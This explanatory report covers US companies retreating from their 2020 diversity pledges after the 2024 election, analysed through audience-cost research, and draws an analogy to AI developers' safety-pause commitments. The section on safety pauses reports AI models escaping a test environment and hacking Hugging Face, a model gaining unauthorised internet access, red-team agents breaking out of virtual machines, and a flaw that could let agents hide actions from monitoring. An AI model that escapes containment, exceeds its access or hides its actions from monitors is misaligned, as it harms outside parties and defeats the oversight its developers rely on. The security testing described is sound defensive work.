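# Corporate reversal of diversity commitments after the 2024 US election, and what it suggests about AI safety pauses

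## What companies promised on diversity and what a safety pause is

Company policies on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) aim to recruit, promote and include people from underrepresented groups. According to TechTarget, the term can cover differences such as race, gender, religion, ethnicity, disability, age, culture and sexual orientation. Starting in the summer of 2020, hundreds of large American companies made public DEI promises or statements of support, most of them about race. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, many of the same companies dropped, renamed or stopped publicizing those promises, and some won government approvals soon afterward.

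The episode raises the question of what happens to a voluntary public promise when the people the company wanted to please lose power. AI developers face a version of this question because some have promised to stop work on dangerous models until they can make them safe, and a government that wants faster AI may prefer that they continue.

### The promises of 2020

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. *We analyzed racial justice statements from the 500 largest US companies*, by Tomaskovic-Devey, Quesada Velazco and Young, covers every statement on racial justice that a Fortune 500 company made in response. Most companies stayed silent, and others offered only symbolic words. About one in five made what the researchers call strong commitments, which put up resources or changed how the business worked, so few companies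 had a serious promise they could later break. The companies that made strong commitments tended to have well-connected DEI staff, recruited from employers with long-established diversity departments. Companies with politically conservative chief executives were much more likely to have stayed silent.

A commitment here is a company's public statement that it will do something the law does not require. The 2020 commitments were of six main kinds, and companies often made several at once. Microsoft, for example, pledged $150 million for its own diversity and inclusion work and a $50 million fund for Black-owned business partners. It also pledged to double the number of its Black-owned suppliers by 2023 and of its Black senior executives by 2025.

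Representation goals drew the most attention. In *Our commitments to racial equity*, a June 2020 note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set a goal of improving the representation of underrepresented groups in leadership "by 30 percent by 2025." The 30 percent is a relative increase. About 96% of Google's US leaders were white or Asian, according to The Star's *Google sets 2025 leadership diversity goal, ends ‘tailgater’ ID checks* (2020). If the other 4% is the baseline, the goal was a little over 5% of US leaders.

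Supplier targets covered purchasing rather than hiring. In October 2020, Google set a goal of spending at least $1 billion a year with diverse-owned suppliers in the United States, including $100 million a year with Black-owned businesses from 2021.

Some companies linked executive pay to diversity. IBM had diversity targets in its pay incentives, and Salesforce described a link between pay and workforce diversity in its financial disclosures until 2025, according to TechTarget. From October 2020, Google's performance reviews for vice presidents and above assessed their support for DEI, but with no stated effect on pay.

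Training was easier to promise. Google began piloting a course on systemic racism in June 2020 and planned to offer it worldwide by early 2021.

Google's charitable arm pledged $12 million to racial justice groups in June 2020. That same year, Walmart committed $100 million over five years to a new center for racial equity, according to the Associated Press' *Walmart becomes latest — and biggest — company to roll back its DEI policies* (2024).

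The last kind of promise was to let an outside group rate the company. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, publishes an annual Corporate Equality Index that rates companies on how they treat LGBTQ+ employees. Participation is voluntary, and Walmart took part until November 2024.

### What no company could drop

None of this changed the legal duty not to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Section 1981, which goes back to the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts, so it covers suppliers as well as staff. A company that closed all its DEI programs would still have to obey both laws. Neither law required Google to set a leadership goal or Walmart to fund a center.

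Federal contractors were a partial exception, because some of their diversity work was a legal obligation. The government required them to take affirmative action in employment for about 60 years, until Trump ended the mandate in January 2025.

The duty and the promises could also conflict. Both statutes protect white workers, so a company could break the law if it met a diversity goal by choosing between applicants on grounds of race. Some companies were already cautious about this kind of risk in 2021, two years before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. JPMorgan Chase, working under lending law, offered $5,000 grants to home buyers in Black and Latino neighborhoods, whatever the buyer's race. Bank officials described this as the closest they could legally get to targeting race, according to The Nation Thailand's *Corporate Americas $50 billion promise to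 confront racial justice* (2021), a reprint of a Washington Post analysis.

There was little to hold companies to their promises. Shareholders sued several companies for failing to live up to DEI commitments in their disclosures. *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) notes that courts dismissed nearly all of these suits because they considered the statements "puffery", the legal term for talk too vague for anyone to rely on. No public body tracked the pledges either, so a company that broke one risked mainly its reputation.

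### How far companies kept their word before the politics changed

A year after the murder, companies had spent little of the money they had pledged. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021), in *American companies pledged $50 billion to Black communities*, reported a count by the consulting firm Creative Investment Research, which found that companies had spent $250 million of the $50 billion or committed it to a specific initiative, or 0.5% of the total. Three months later, the Washington Post found a higher figure for the 50 most valuable public companies. They had pledged at least $49.5 billion, and 37 of them confirmed paying out at least $1.7 billion, or about 3%. Seven companies that shared data on their pledges refused to say how much they had spent.

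These numbers are weaker evidence of bad faith than they look. Some of the grants were to run for up to a decade and JPMorgan's lending for five years, so nobody should have expected most of the money by August 2021.

Of the total pledged, $45.2 billion, or more than 90%, was in loans or investments from which the companies could profit. JPMorgan and Bank of America accounted for nearly all of that. Some of it resembled business the banks already did. JPMorgan's plan for $12 billion in home loans over five years amounted to a 28% increase over its 2019 lending to Black and Latino borrowers. Outright grants came to $4.2 billion, less than 1% of what the 50 companies earned in a single year. About $70 million of the grants went to organizations that focus on criminal justice, although a police killing had prompted the pledges.

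Corporate enthusiasm for diversity pledges was declining at least two years before the election, even as the total amount pledged grew. McKinsey's *Corporate commitments to racial justice* put the running total for roughly the thousand largest US companies at about $200 billion in May 2021 and $340 billion in October 2022. The first figure is four times Creative Investment Research's total for the same month, which suggests how loosely pledges could be counted. But 18% of companies pledged money between May and November 2020, 10% in the following half-year, and only 8% in the 17 months after that. In that last period, 16 financial companies supplied 93% of the value. Companies also made fewer public statements, with the steepest fall in promises about their own workplaces. Tomaskovic-Devey and colleagues found from LinkedIn profiles that the number of DEI jobs in the United States jumped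 in 2020 but was falling by 2022.

Small, specific promises did better. By October 2020 Google had paid out almost all of its $12 million for racial justice groups, and local partners had received over $9 million of a $50 million fund for small businesses. Google's later web page, *Our commitments to racial equity*, described the company as "on track" to meet its 2025 representation goals. This was Google's own account, but outsiders could compare it with the diversity report Google published each year at the time. Most of the 2020 statements did not allow such a comparison.

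For companies in general, the best evidence on whether talk matched hiring comes from Baker and colleagues. They counted DEI terms in about 1.4 million securities filings from 2008 through 2021 and compared the counts with estimates of each company's US workforce, which a data firm had built from online profiles. The average number of DEI terms rose fivefold, while the average share of employees who were women or non-white rose only modestly. Companies with more diverse staffs talked about diversity more, but workforce diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in talk.

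They then identified companies that ranked higher on talk than on diversity, which they call "diversity washers." These companies went on to hire fewer women and non-white candidates, even in junior jobs, which suggests they were not just announcing plans they had yet to carry out. They were also more likely to incur penalties for discrimination. Yet these companies got better scores from agencies that rate social and environmental conduct, and more investment from funds that consider such scores, so they benefited from talking about diversity without hiring for it, at least while those investors rewarded the talk.

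The study compares companies with one another, and many of its results lose statistical significance when the researchers look only at changes within the same company over time. Its data also stop in 2021, too early to judge a goal set for 2025. The study is good evidence that what a company said about diversity was a poor guide to its workforce, but only suggestive evidence about whether the particular promises of 2020 failed.

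*The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, a working paper by David Larcker, Edward Watts and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It followed 315 public companies through nearly 1,300 diversity scandals between 2008 and 2022. Murray (2025) gives the figures in *After DEI Controversies, Companies Talk Up Diversity. Hiring Tells Another Story*. After a scandal, companies became nearly 18% more likely to mention DEI in their proxy statements to shareholders. Their hiring of women and people of color rose by 0.8% from a base of 58%, mostly in junior and back-office jobs, while diversity among senior hires fell. More women and people of color also left, so the overall makeup of the workforce shifted by 0.4 percentage points. The researchers found no significant relationship between how much more a company talked about DEI and how its hiring changed.

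If this is right, a company that later deleted its diversity language may have changed less than the headlines implied, because the language often came with few concrete commitments. The minority of companies that had set numerical targets, deadlines and budgets would have had the most to break.

### What a safety pause is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. California's law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts that definition. A safety pause is a halt in training or releasing such models until the developer meets stated safety conditions. Models acquire their abilities in training, so a halt delays the next product and gives rivals time to catch up. A promise to pause is a commitment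 in the same sense as a hiring goal. The large difference is that the company doesn't have to do anything until a danger appears, and then it may have to give up a great deal at once.

People use "pause" for three different things, and OpenAI went through all of them by October 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy document, committed the company to pausing development once a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, so that it had time to work out further protections (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic also promised to pause.

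Another is a pause under way. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold then, and many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. The halt was partial, as smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI estimated that the added monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and wrote that the new security requirements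 had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Forlini describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

The third is a pause that ends because the developer has met its conditions. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

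A developer that resumes on those terms keeps its promise. It would break the promise by restarting before the conditions were met, or by failing to stop when the danger appeared. It could also withdraw the promise in advance, which is closer to what companies did with their diversity goals.

From outside, these can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI set the conditions for its September pause and also judged that it had met them. The same week OpenAI described the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, disclosed holes they had found in its internal systems during an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that they had not verified the fixes.

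## When breaking a public promise costs a company and when it pays

No court was likely to enforce the diversity promises of 2020, and no public body tracked them. A company keeps such a promise as long as keeping it is worth more than breaking it, which depends largely on how the people who heard it would react. Political scientists have studied such reactions since the 1990s, mostly in cases where presidents threaten war. They use the term "audience cost" for what a promise-maker loses because an audience disapproves of its backing down.

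### How punishment at home makes a threat believable

The theory took its current form in a 1994 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. It deals with crises in which two governments want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and neither knows how far the other would go to get it. An opponent learns very little from a private threat to fight, because a bluffing government would make the same threat.

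A public threat is different because the leader's own voters hear it too. Suppose a leader would lose 2 points, on some common scale, by conceding the territory and 4 by going to war. The leader would concede. But if the leader first threatens war in public, and voters would punish a retreat by a further 3 points, the leader would lose 5 by conceding and still only 4 by fighting, so the leader will fight. An opponent who understands the leader's domestic politics has good reason to take the threat seriously.

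In Fearon's model a crisis is a "war of attrition." At each moment both leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down hurts a leader more the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders with little will to fight do better to quit early, before retreat does them much harm. A leader who stays in therefore reveals something about their resolve, and each side gradually learns whether the other would prefer a settlement or a war. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to have the stronger audiences.

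The prospect of being punished for breaking a promise is useful to whoever makes the promise, including an employer. A job applicant has little reason to believe in a company's hiring goal if they think the company could drop it without being punished.

But the punishment for backing down matters only relative to what a leader would lose by following through, as Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), which reports their own experiments on presidential threats. If voters in the example above would also punish a war by 3, the leader would lose 7 by fighting and 5 by conceding, and so would back down after all. Similarly, a company may break a promise that has become expensive to keep, even if the public dislikes broken promises as much as before.

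### What changes when a company makes the promise

A company has several audiences, meaning groups whose approval matters to it, and each can punish it in a different way. Customers can buy elsewhere, staff can quit, investors can sell their shares, and officials can delay a merger or give a contract to someone else. Unlike a president, whose critics and supporters all vote in the same election, a company can lose one audience's goodwill for years and still benefit overall if it pleases another audience enough.

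Punishing a company also takes more effort than punishing a politician. A voter already at the polls gives up nothing by marking a different name, while a customer has to forgo a product or drive to another store. In *The Cost of Doing Politics*, a study of consumer boycotts over corporate political donations, Jane Sumner argues that boycotts mainly damage a company's reputation rather than threaten its sales, and that people use them to signal their own political inclinations. She also warns that boycotts may encourage companies to seek influence in largely invisible ways.

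A company that wants out of a promise can let a program lapse without announcing it. That protects it from customers who never find out, but an official who wanted the program gone may not find out either, and so can't reward the company. To get credit from one audience, a company usually has to let the others find out too.

The audience can also change. In Fearon's model, the leader faces the same public throughout the crisis, and that public punishes retreat. The federal government was an audience for corporate diversity policy both under President Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021, and under Trump from January 2025, but the two administrations wanted different things from companies. The equivalent in Fearon's crisis would be replacing a large part of the electorate halfway through with people who reward retreat. The original theory doesn't allow for such a change, and adding it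 is the most important adjustment for the diversity case.

Corporate reversals are also harder to interpret than a leader's retreat from a threat. A leader threatens a foreign government, but voters at home punish the leader for backing down. A company that promises to hire more Black managers is addressing some of the same staff and customers who would later punish it, and many of them want the policy for its own sake. If they are angry when the company drops it, they may be reacting to the loss of the policy, the broken promise, or both. The inconsistency penalty is the part that comes from the broken promise itself, whatever the audience thinks of the policy. Researchers have tried to isolate it with survey experiments.

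### Evidence that backing down is unpopular

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reported the first direct evidence of such costs. Political scientist Michael Tomz had 1,127 American adults read about a hypothetical crisis in which one country sends its military to take over a neighbor. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and others that he threatened to intervene. In both versions the invasion succeeded and the United States sent no troops, so the only difference was the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the threat.

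The penalty for backing down appeared throughout the population, and it was larger among politically active citizens, who are most likely to influence policy. It also grew as the president went further before backing down. In Trager and Vavreck's narrower reading of that last result, the penalty was larger once fighting had begun, but Tomz found no evidence that adding a display of force to a verbal threat increased it. If the same is true of companies, making a promise more emphatically may do little to bind them.

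Tomz compared a president who made a threat and backed down with one who never made a threat. That is the right comparison for a leader deciding whether to make a public promise. It is less useful for the companies, which by 2024 had already made their promises and had to decide whether to keep them.

### Separating the broken word from the policy

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, addressed this by adding a third group of respondents, who read about a president who makes the threat and carries it out. This let them split Tomz's penalty in two. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 60% approve of a president who stays out from the start, 50% of one who threatens and then fights, and 44% of one who threatens and backs down. The whole penalty for backing down is 16 points. Ten of those points are what Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost, because even a president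 who keeps his word loses them for making the threat and acting on it. The other six come from failing to follow through.

In their experiment, Kertzer and Brutger found that leaders were penalized both for making a threat and for backing down from it. They concluded that the usual experimental design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Supporters of a forceful foreign policy tend to dislike the retreat, while people wary of military force tend to dislike the threat. A leader whose base is wary of force may therefore lose little by backing down.

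The public sometimes prefers the retreat. In *Trade Rage* (2021), Don Casler and Richard Clark applied the same three-way comparison to trade. In their scenarios, a president facing a trade deficit with another country leaves things as they are, threatens tariffs and backs down, or threatens tariffs and imposes them. They varied the country and the president's party. Americans generally supported backing down. Presumably many did not want the tariffs, and their relief outweighed any annoyance at the empty threat.

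If people cared only about consistency, they would also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. A 2015 experiment by Levy and colleagues found that they do. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021, with a different result. Respondents again penalized a president who threatened to fight and then stayed out, but they supported a president who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. One failed replication is not conclusive, but it suggests that the penalty for breaking a promise depends on the direction of the reversal.

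For the diversity case, the narrower question is whether people who like the new policy still punish the broken promise. Stephen Chaudoin tested this in "Promises or Policies?" (2014), an experiment on trade. He asked Americans to judge restrictions on imports, told some of them that the restrictions would break an international agreement, and compared the responses of people with different views on trade. People with a firm preference for or against free trade reacted only weakly to the news about the agreement, while those without a firm opinion reacted more.

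Committed free traders already object to the restrictions, so they have little room to object more. Protectionists are getting what they want and seem willing to overlook the broken promise. Chaudoin's result implies that if a company dropped a diversity goal, opponents of the goal would mostly forgive it for breaking its word. Strong supporters would be angry, though mainly about the policy. People with no strong view on DEI would be the most likely to judge the company on whether it kept its word, but they may not have been following the story.

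Trade agreements are a dry subject, however, and in 2020 many companies described their diversity goals as a matter of justice.

### Moral promises and acceptable excuses

In 2017 the psychologists Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt published 15 studies of leaders who change their minds on a moral question. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of them. Nearly 800 people, recruited online, read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician justified it either on moral grounds ("it's a matter of justice") or on practical ones, such as the cost of changing government systems. The participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides, and gave a second rating.

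Participants saw politicians whose first position had been moral as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those whose first position had been practical, but not as more courageous. The perceived hypocrisy lowered the ratings of effectiveness and support. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought the politician hypocritical, though slightly less so than others did.

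The team found the same pattern with managers and business leaders, including one manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. Some of the 15 studies showed no significant effect, but the researchers found a modest one when they pooled all the data, from nearly 6,000 people.

Chaudoin found that protectionists hardly minded a broken agreement, but the two results can both be right. Kreps and her colleagues studied moral positions, and reversing them may carry a larger penalty. They also measured how hypocritical the leader seemed, and a person can think a leader hypocritical and still welcome the decision. For a company, the safest reading is that audiences who welcome a reversal will think somewhat less of its character, but that this will seldom outweigh their satisfaction with the policy.

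Surprise may explain part of the moral effect. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* describes later experiments by Jacob Teeny and his coauthors, in which participants read about a man who went back on a position. As in the earlier work, they judged him more hypocritical when he had held it on moral grounds. They also thought the position had been harder to change and were more surprised that he had abandoned it. If surprise causes much of the harm, a company that reverses after dozens of others should suffer less than the first one did, because its reversal is no longer surprising.

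Huppert and colleagues (2023) found a reason why many companies make strong moral promises, even though modest, hedged ones would seem safer. They compared people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and occasionally lied, with people who said that lying is never acceptable and then lied anyway. Participants trusted the hypocrites more, because they took the absolute position as a sign of how the person would behave in future, even after that person had failed to live up to it. A company deciding what to say in June 2020 may have faced similar incentives, since a strong moral statement earned approval at once and any penalty for breaking it was years away.

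Leaders can also reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining why they did it. In "When Backing Down Is the Right Decision" (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz told Americans about a president who threatened to send troops to stop an invasion and then did not send them. The penalty was considerably smaller when the president explained that new information had shown intervention to be a mistake. In "Is There a Trump Effect" (2019), Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf found that a justification reduces the penalty among supporters of both parties.

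Kreps and her colleagues found excuses less helpful. When they told participants that a transforming experience, such as spending time with a death row inmate, had changed a leader's mind, participants rated the leader as more courageous but still hypocritical.

A company that wants to drop a diversity goal can easily justify it by saying that the law has changed, which would be partly true for many companies after 2023. But this explanation is weak evidence of the company's real reason, because a company that was looking for a way out would say the same thing.

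### Adding up the audiences

The theory, adapted to companies, fits in one line:

R = S + E + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − kᵢ)

This summary of the theory is the report's own, not one proposed by the researchers above. R is the company's gain from reversing its promise, compared with keeping it. If R is positive, reversing pays. S is the cost the company saves, such as the budget of a program it closes. E is the expected legal loss it avoids, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability.

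The last part is a sum over all the company's audiences. For audience i, wᵢ is how much its approval matters to the company, and pᵢ is how much it prefers the new policy to the old one, which is negative if it prefers the old. The inconsistency penalty, kᵢ, always counts against reversing, because even an audience that likes the new policy may think less of a company that broke its word.

The formula separates two ways the government can affect a company. The expected loss from a possible agency lawsuit over the company's diversity program belongs in E. The government's own term in the sum covers only official favor, meaning discretionary benefits such as a merger approval or a contract. Counting a threatened lawsuit in both terms would exaggerate the case for reversing.

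Suppose a company has only two audiences, its customers and the federal government. The numbers here are invented and only show how the parts fit together. Before an election, closing the program would save 0.5 and there is no legal risk. Both audiences have a weight of 1, prefer the old policy (p = −1), and have an inconsistency penalty of 0.5. After the election, the legal risk rises to 1, the government's weight doubles to 2, and the new government prefers the new policy (p = 2). Customers' views do not change.

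| Part of the sum | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Cost saved, S | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal loss avoided, E | 0 | 1 |
| Customers, w(p − k) | 1 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.5 | 1 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Government, w(p − k) | 1 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.5 | 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3 |
| Gain from reversing, R | −2.5 | 3 |

Instead of losing 2.5 by reversing, the company now gains 3. An observer who looked only at customers would find no reason for the change, and might conclude that the company had never meant what it said. But the formula gives the same result whether or not the company was sincere, because it doesn't include the company's own belief in diversity.

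Of the total change of 5.5, legal risk accounts for 1 and the government's term for 4.5. The change in which policy the government preferred matters most. If the government had become twice as important to the company but still preferred the old policy, its term would have been −3 and reversing would have lost the company 3 overall. If the government had changed its preference without becoming more important, R would still have been 1.5.

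Only a large change in conditions would stop this company from reversing. R would fall to zero if customers mattered three times as much as they do, or if the new government disliked the broken promise as much as it likes the new policy (k = 2). The second is hard to imagine of officials who had asked for the change. They might still penalize the company somewhat, because they may reasonably wonder whether a company that dropped one promise under pressure will keep the next one.

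With the same numbers, a company that needs nothing from Washington and faces no legal risk keeps its promise. Breaking it would save less than the company would lose from unhappy customers, so R is −1. Two companies that made identical promises to identical customers can therefore act differently after an election because one of them has a merger awaiting approval.

The experiments show that this arithmetic is too simple in treating p and k as separate numbers. Chaudoin's result suggests that k is small for people with strong views on the policy. Kreps and her colleagues' work suggests that k is larger for a promise made in moral terms, and Levendusky and Horowitz's suggests that a good excuse reduces it. Audiences also watch one another, so customers who think a company gave in to political pressure may resent the decision more than if it had been made for business reasons.

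### Why audience costs are hard to observe

Audience costs are hard to estimate from what happened to leaders who backed down, because leaders can see the punishment coming. A sensible leader who expects heavy punishment for backing down either avoids the threat or carries it out, so that punishment never shows up in the record. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco explain in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Eighteen years after Fearon's paper, Gartzke and Lupu wrote in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that there was no compelling empirical case for or against his argument, although much of their discipline had grown fond of it.

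Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to get around the problem by using a model in which leaders anticipate the punishment. They inferred how severe the punishment would have to be in each of 125 countries to explain which disputes leaders entered and left. The estimates depend on the model being roughly right about how leaders think.

A company that expects to miss a hiring target can avoid setting one, or word it too vaguely for anyone to check. Most large companies did one or the other in 2020. The specific promises therefore came disproportionately from companies that expected to keep them. When conditions change, the companies that openly break their promises will tend to be those with the least to lose. Even if they suffer little, the companies that kept their promises might have suffered more by breaking them.

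Few executives in the summer of 2020 could have planned around the federal policies of 2025, so they did not choose their diversity promises with those policies in mind. The election then changed what the government wanted from all of them at about the same time. This makes the diversity case better than most, because it removes some of the bias in which companies made promises. It does not reduce the bias that comes from companies choosing whether to break them.

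Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides at random which leader backs down. But respondents lose nothing by expressing disapproval in a survey. Someone who rates a president lower may still vote for the same party, and a shopper who calls a retailer hypocritical may still want the cheapest groceries. Participants in the experiments are also all told about the broken promise, while most customers of a real company never read its diversity report and will not notice when it stops publishing one.

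There is also some doubt about what the surveys measure. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a placebo test. Researchers gave some Americans the usual story about a US president backing down from a threat and gave others the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. If people punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation, as Tomz had tentatively suggested, they should not care when a foreign leader makes one. But respondents also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis argue in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) that earlier surveys mixed several motives together, and that most of the measured penalty is a judgment that the leader is incompetent.

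This result is ambiguous for companies. It suggests that people think less of almost anyone who backs down, which could plausibly include a chief executive. But the dislike is mild and extends even to leaders with no power over the respondent, so few people may act on it. The experiments are good evidence that an inconsistency penalty exists and that it is usually smaller than people's feelings about the policy itself. They reveal very little about its size in dollars, for which share prices, sales and resignations are better evidence.

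## How legal and political pressure on diversity programs changed

Between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, companies came to expect larger legal losses from their diversity programs, conservative customers became better organized against them, and the federal government went from supporting the programs to opposing them. In the formula above, each change made reversing more advantageous. Many companies faced more than one of these pressures at once, but the pressures did not all begin at the same time, and their order helps distinguish their effects.

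### The 2023 ruling and the lawsuits after it

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The justices relied on the Constitution's equal protection clause and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. Private hiring falls mainly under Title VII and Section 1981, and the Court did not rule on either. It also left in place two decisions from 1979 and 1987 that let employers give limited preference to underrepresented groups in jobs that had traditionally excluded them.

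Even so, employers' programs looked more vulnerable to legal challenge. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that Title VII forbids discrimination in much the same words as Title VI. A majority that had rejected racial preferences for students also seemed unlikely to uphold them for employees.

Fortune (2024) reported that after the ruling, right-wing groups began filing complaints and lawsuits over DEI programs against companies, governments and venture capitalists. One of the busiest was America First Legal, led by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller. Edward Blum, who had organized the case against Harvard, used another of his groups, the American Alliance for Equal Rights, to sue over programs that were open only to certain races. Several law firms opened their diversity fellowships to everyone, and Blum dropped his suits against them.

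The group's best-known victory was against the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm that ran a contest offering $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. In June 2024 a federal appeals court in Atlanta blocked the contest, finding that it probably violated Section 1981. The fund closed the contest as part of a settlement, so the case never reached a final judgment.

Two Supreme Court decisions then made it easier for any worker to sue. *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) held that an employee challenging a discriminatory transfer must show some harm, but not significant harm. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. Neither case was about a DEI program, but the rulings gave a white employee excluded from a mentoring scheme, for example, a better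 chance in court.

### The social media campaigns of 2024

A social media campaign can take days rather than the years a lawsuit takes. *DEI Post Election Analysis* (2024) called Robby Starbuck the most prominent voice against corporate DEI. Starbuck, a conservative activist and former music video director, collected details of a company's policies, often from its own staff, and published them to his followers or threatened to. He started with companies that had many conservative customers. A conservative boycott had ended Bud Light's run as the best-selling American beer in 2023, so executives had good reason to take him seriously.

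His first target was Tractor Supply, a retailer that sells to farmers and rural households. It dropped its DEI goals in June 2024, within weeks of his first posts, and John Deere and Harley-Davidson retreated from some of their policies by the end of August. Biden was still president then, and the federal government favored DEI, so pressure from activists and customers was enough to make companies retreat, at least those with this kind of customer.

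### The election and the order of January 2025

Observers expected the election to speed this up. The day after the vote, *GOP Election Wins May Set Stage For Curbing Workplace DEI* (Gurrieri, 2024) predicted new efforts to curtail workplace diversity programs. Paul Wolfe, a former head of human resources at several large companies, told Fortune that some companies that already wanted a way out would use Trump's rhetoric "to step away from some of these things."

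On his first day in office, January 20, 2025, Trump ordered an end to DEI programs within the federal government. The next day he signed Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025), which was aimed at private employers too. A president cannot rewrite Title VII by executive order, but he can set the terms of federal contracts and tell agencies what to investigate.

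The order revoked the 1965 executive order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action. Contractors could keep following the old rules for 90 days, but the Labor Department office that enforced them had to stop immediately. The office also had to stop "allowing or encouraging" contractors to balance their workforces by race or sex. Within about three months, a contractor could have to defend hiring goals it had previously been required to set.

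The order required every agency to include two new terms in each contract and grant. The company must certify that it runs no DEI programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law, and it must agree that its compliance with that law is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

The second term was included because of the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. The act makes a company liable if it knowingly makes a false statement to get paid, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could have influenced the payment. Without the term, a contractor accused of discrimination could argue that the government would have paid anyway because it wanted the goods or services. By signing, the contractor gives up much of that argument, although judges may still consider how the government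 actually behaved.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *DOJ Announces $17 Million False Claims Act Resolution* explains that the government can recover three times its damages under the False Claims Act, plus the costs of the suit. It can also collect a penalty for every false claim, which in 2025 ran from about $14,000 to $28,600. Suppose a company sends 100 invoices under a $10 million contract, and a court finds all of them false. The company owes $1.4 million to $2.9 million in penalties even if the court decides that the government got what it paid for. If the court decides that the government lost the full price, the company owes another $30 million. A company can't know in advance which way a court will decide. In an ordinary Title VII case, by contrast, a worker can recover at most $300,000 in compensatory and punitive damages, even from the largest employers, plus back pay.

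Private citizens can bring these suits on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Potential plaintiffs include activist groups and any employee who has seen an internal memo on hiring goals.

The order also affected companies with no federal contracts. It gave the attorney general 120 days to write a plan for discouraging illegal DEI, and it required each agency to identify up to nine potential investigations for that plan. Eligible targets included publicly traded companies, large nonprofits, foundations with at least $500 million and universities with endowments above $1 billion. The 15 cabinet departments alone could have named 135 organizations. The plan went to a White House adviser, and the order didn't require anyone to publish it, so a company had no sure way to find out whether an agency had named it.

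The order does not define an illegal DEI program. It forbids whatever existing law forbids, and it expressly allows contractors to engage in speech the First Amendment protects. It mentions the 2023 ruling only to require guidance for schools and universities. Read literally, it required very little of a company whose programs were already lawful. Much of the pressure it put on companies came from doubt about which programs were lawful and from the consequences of being wrong.

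### What officials did with it

The Justice Department launched a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative in May 2025 to use the False Claims Act against contractors' DEI practices. The first settlement came in April 2026, when IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043, according to the Justice Department's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*. The government alleged that IBM had tied bonuses to demographic targets through a "diversity modifier," changed interview criteria to get diverse slates of candidates, set race and sex goals for business units, and limited some training and mentoring to certain groups. IBM denied the allegations, according to Latham & Watkins, and there was no finding of liability.

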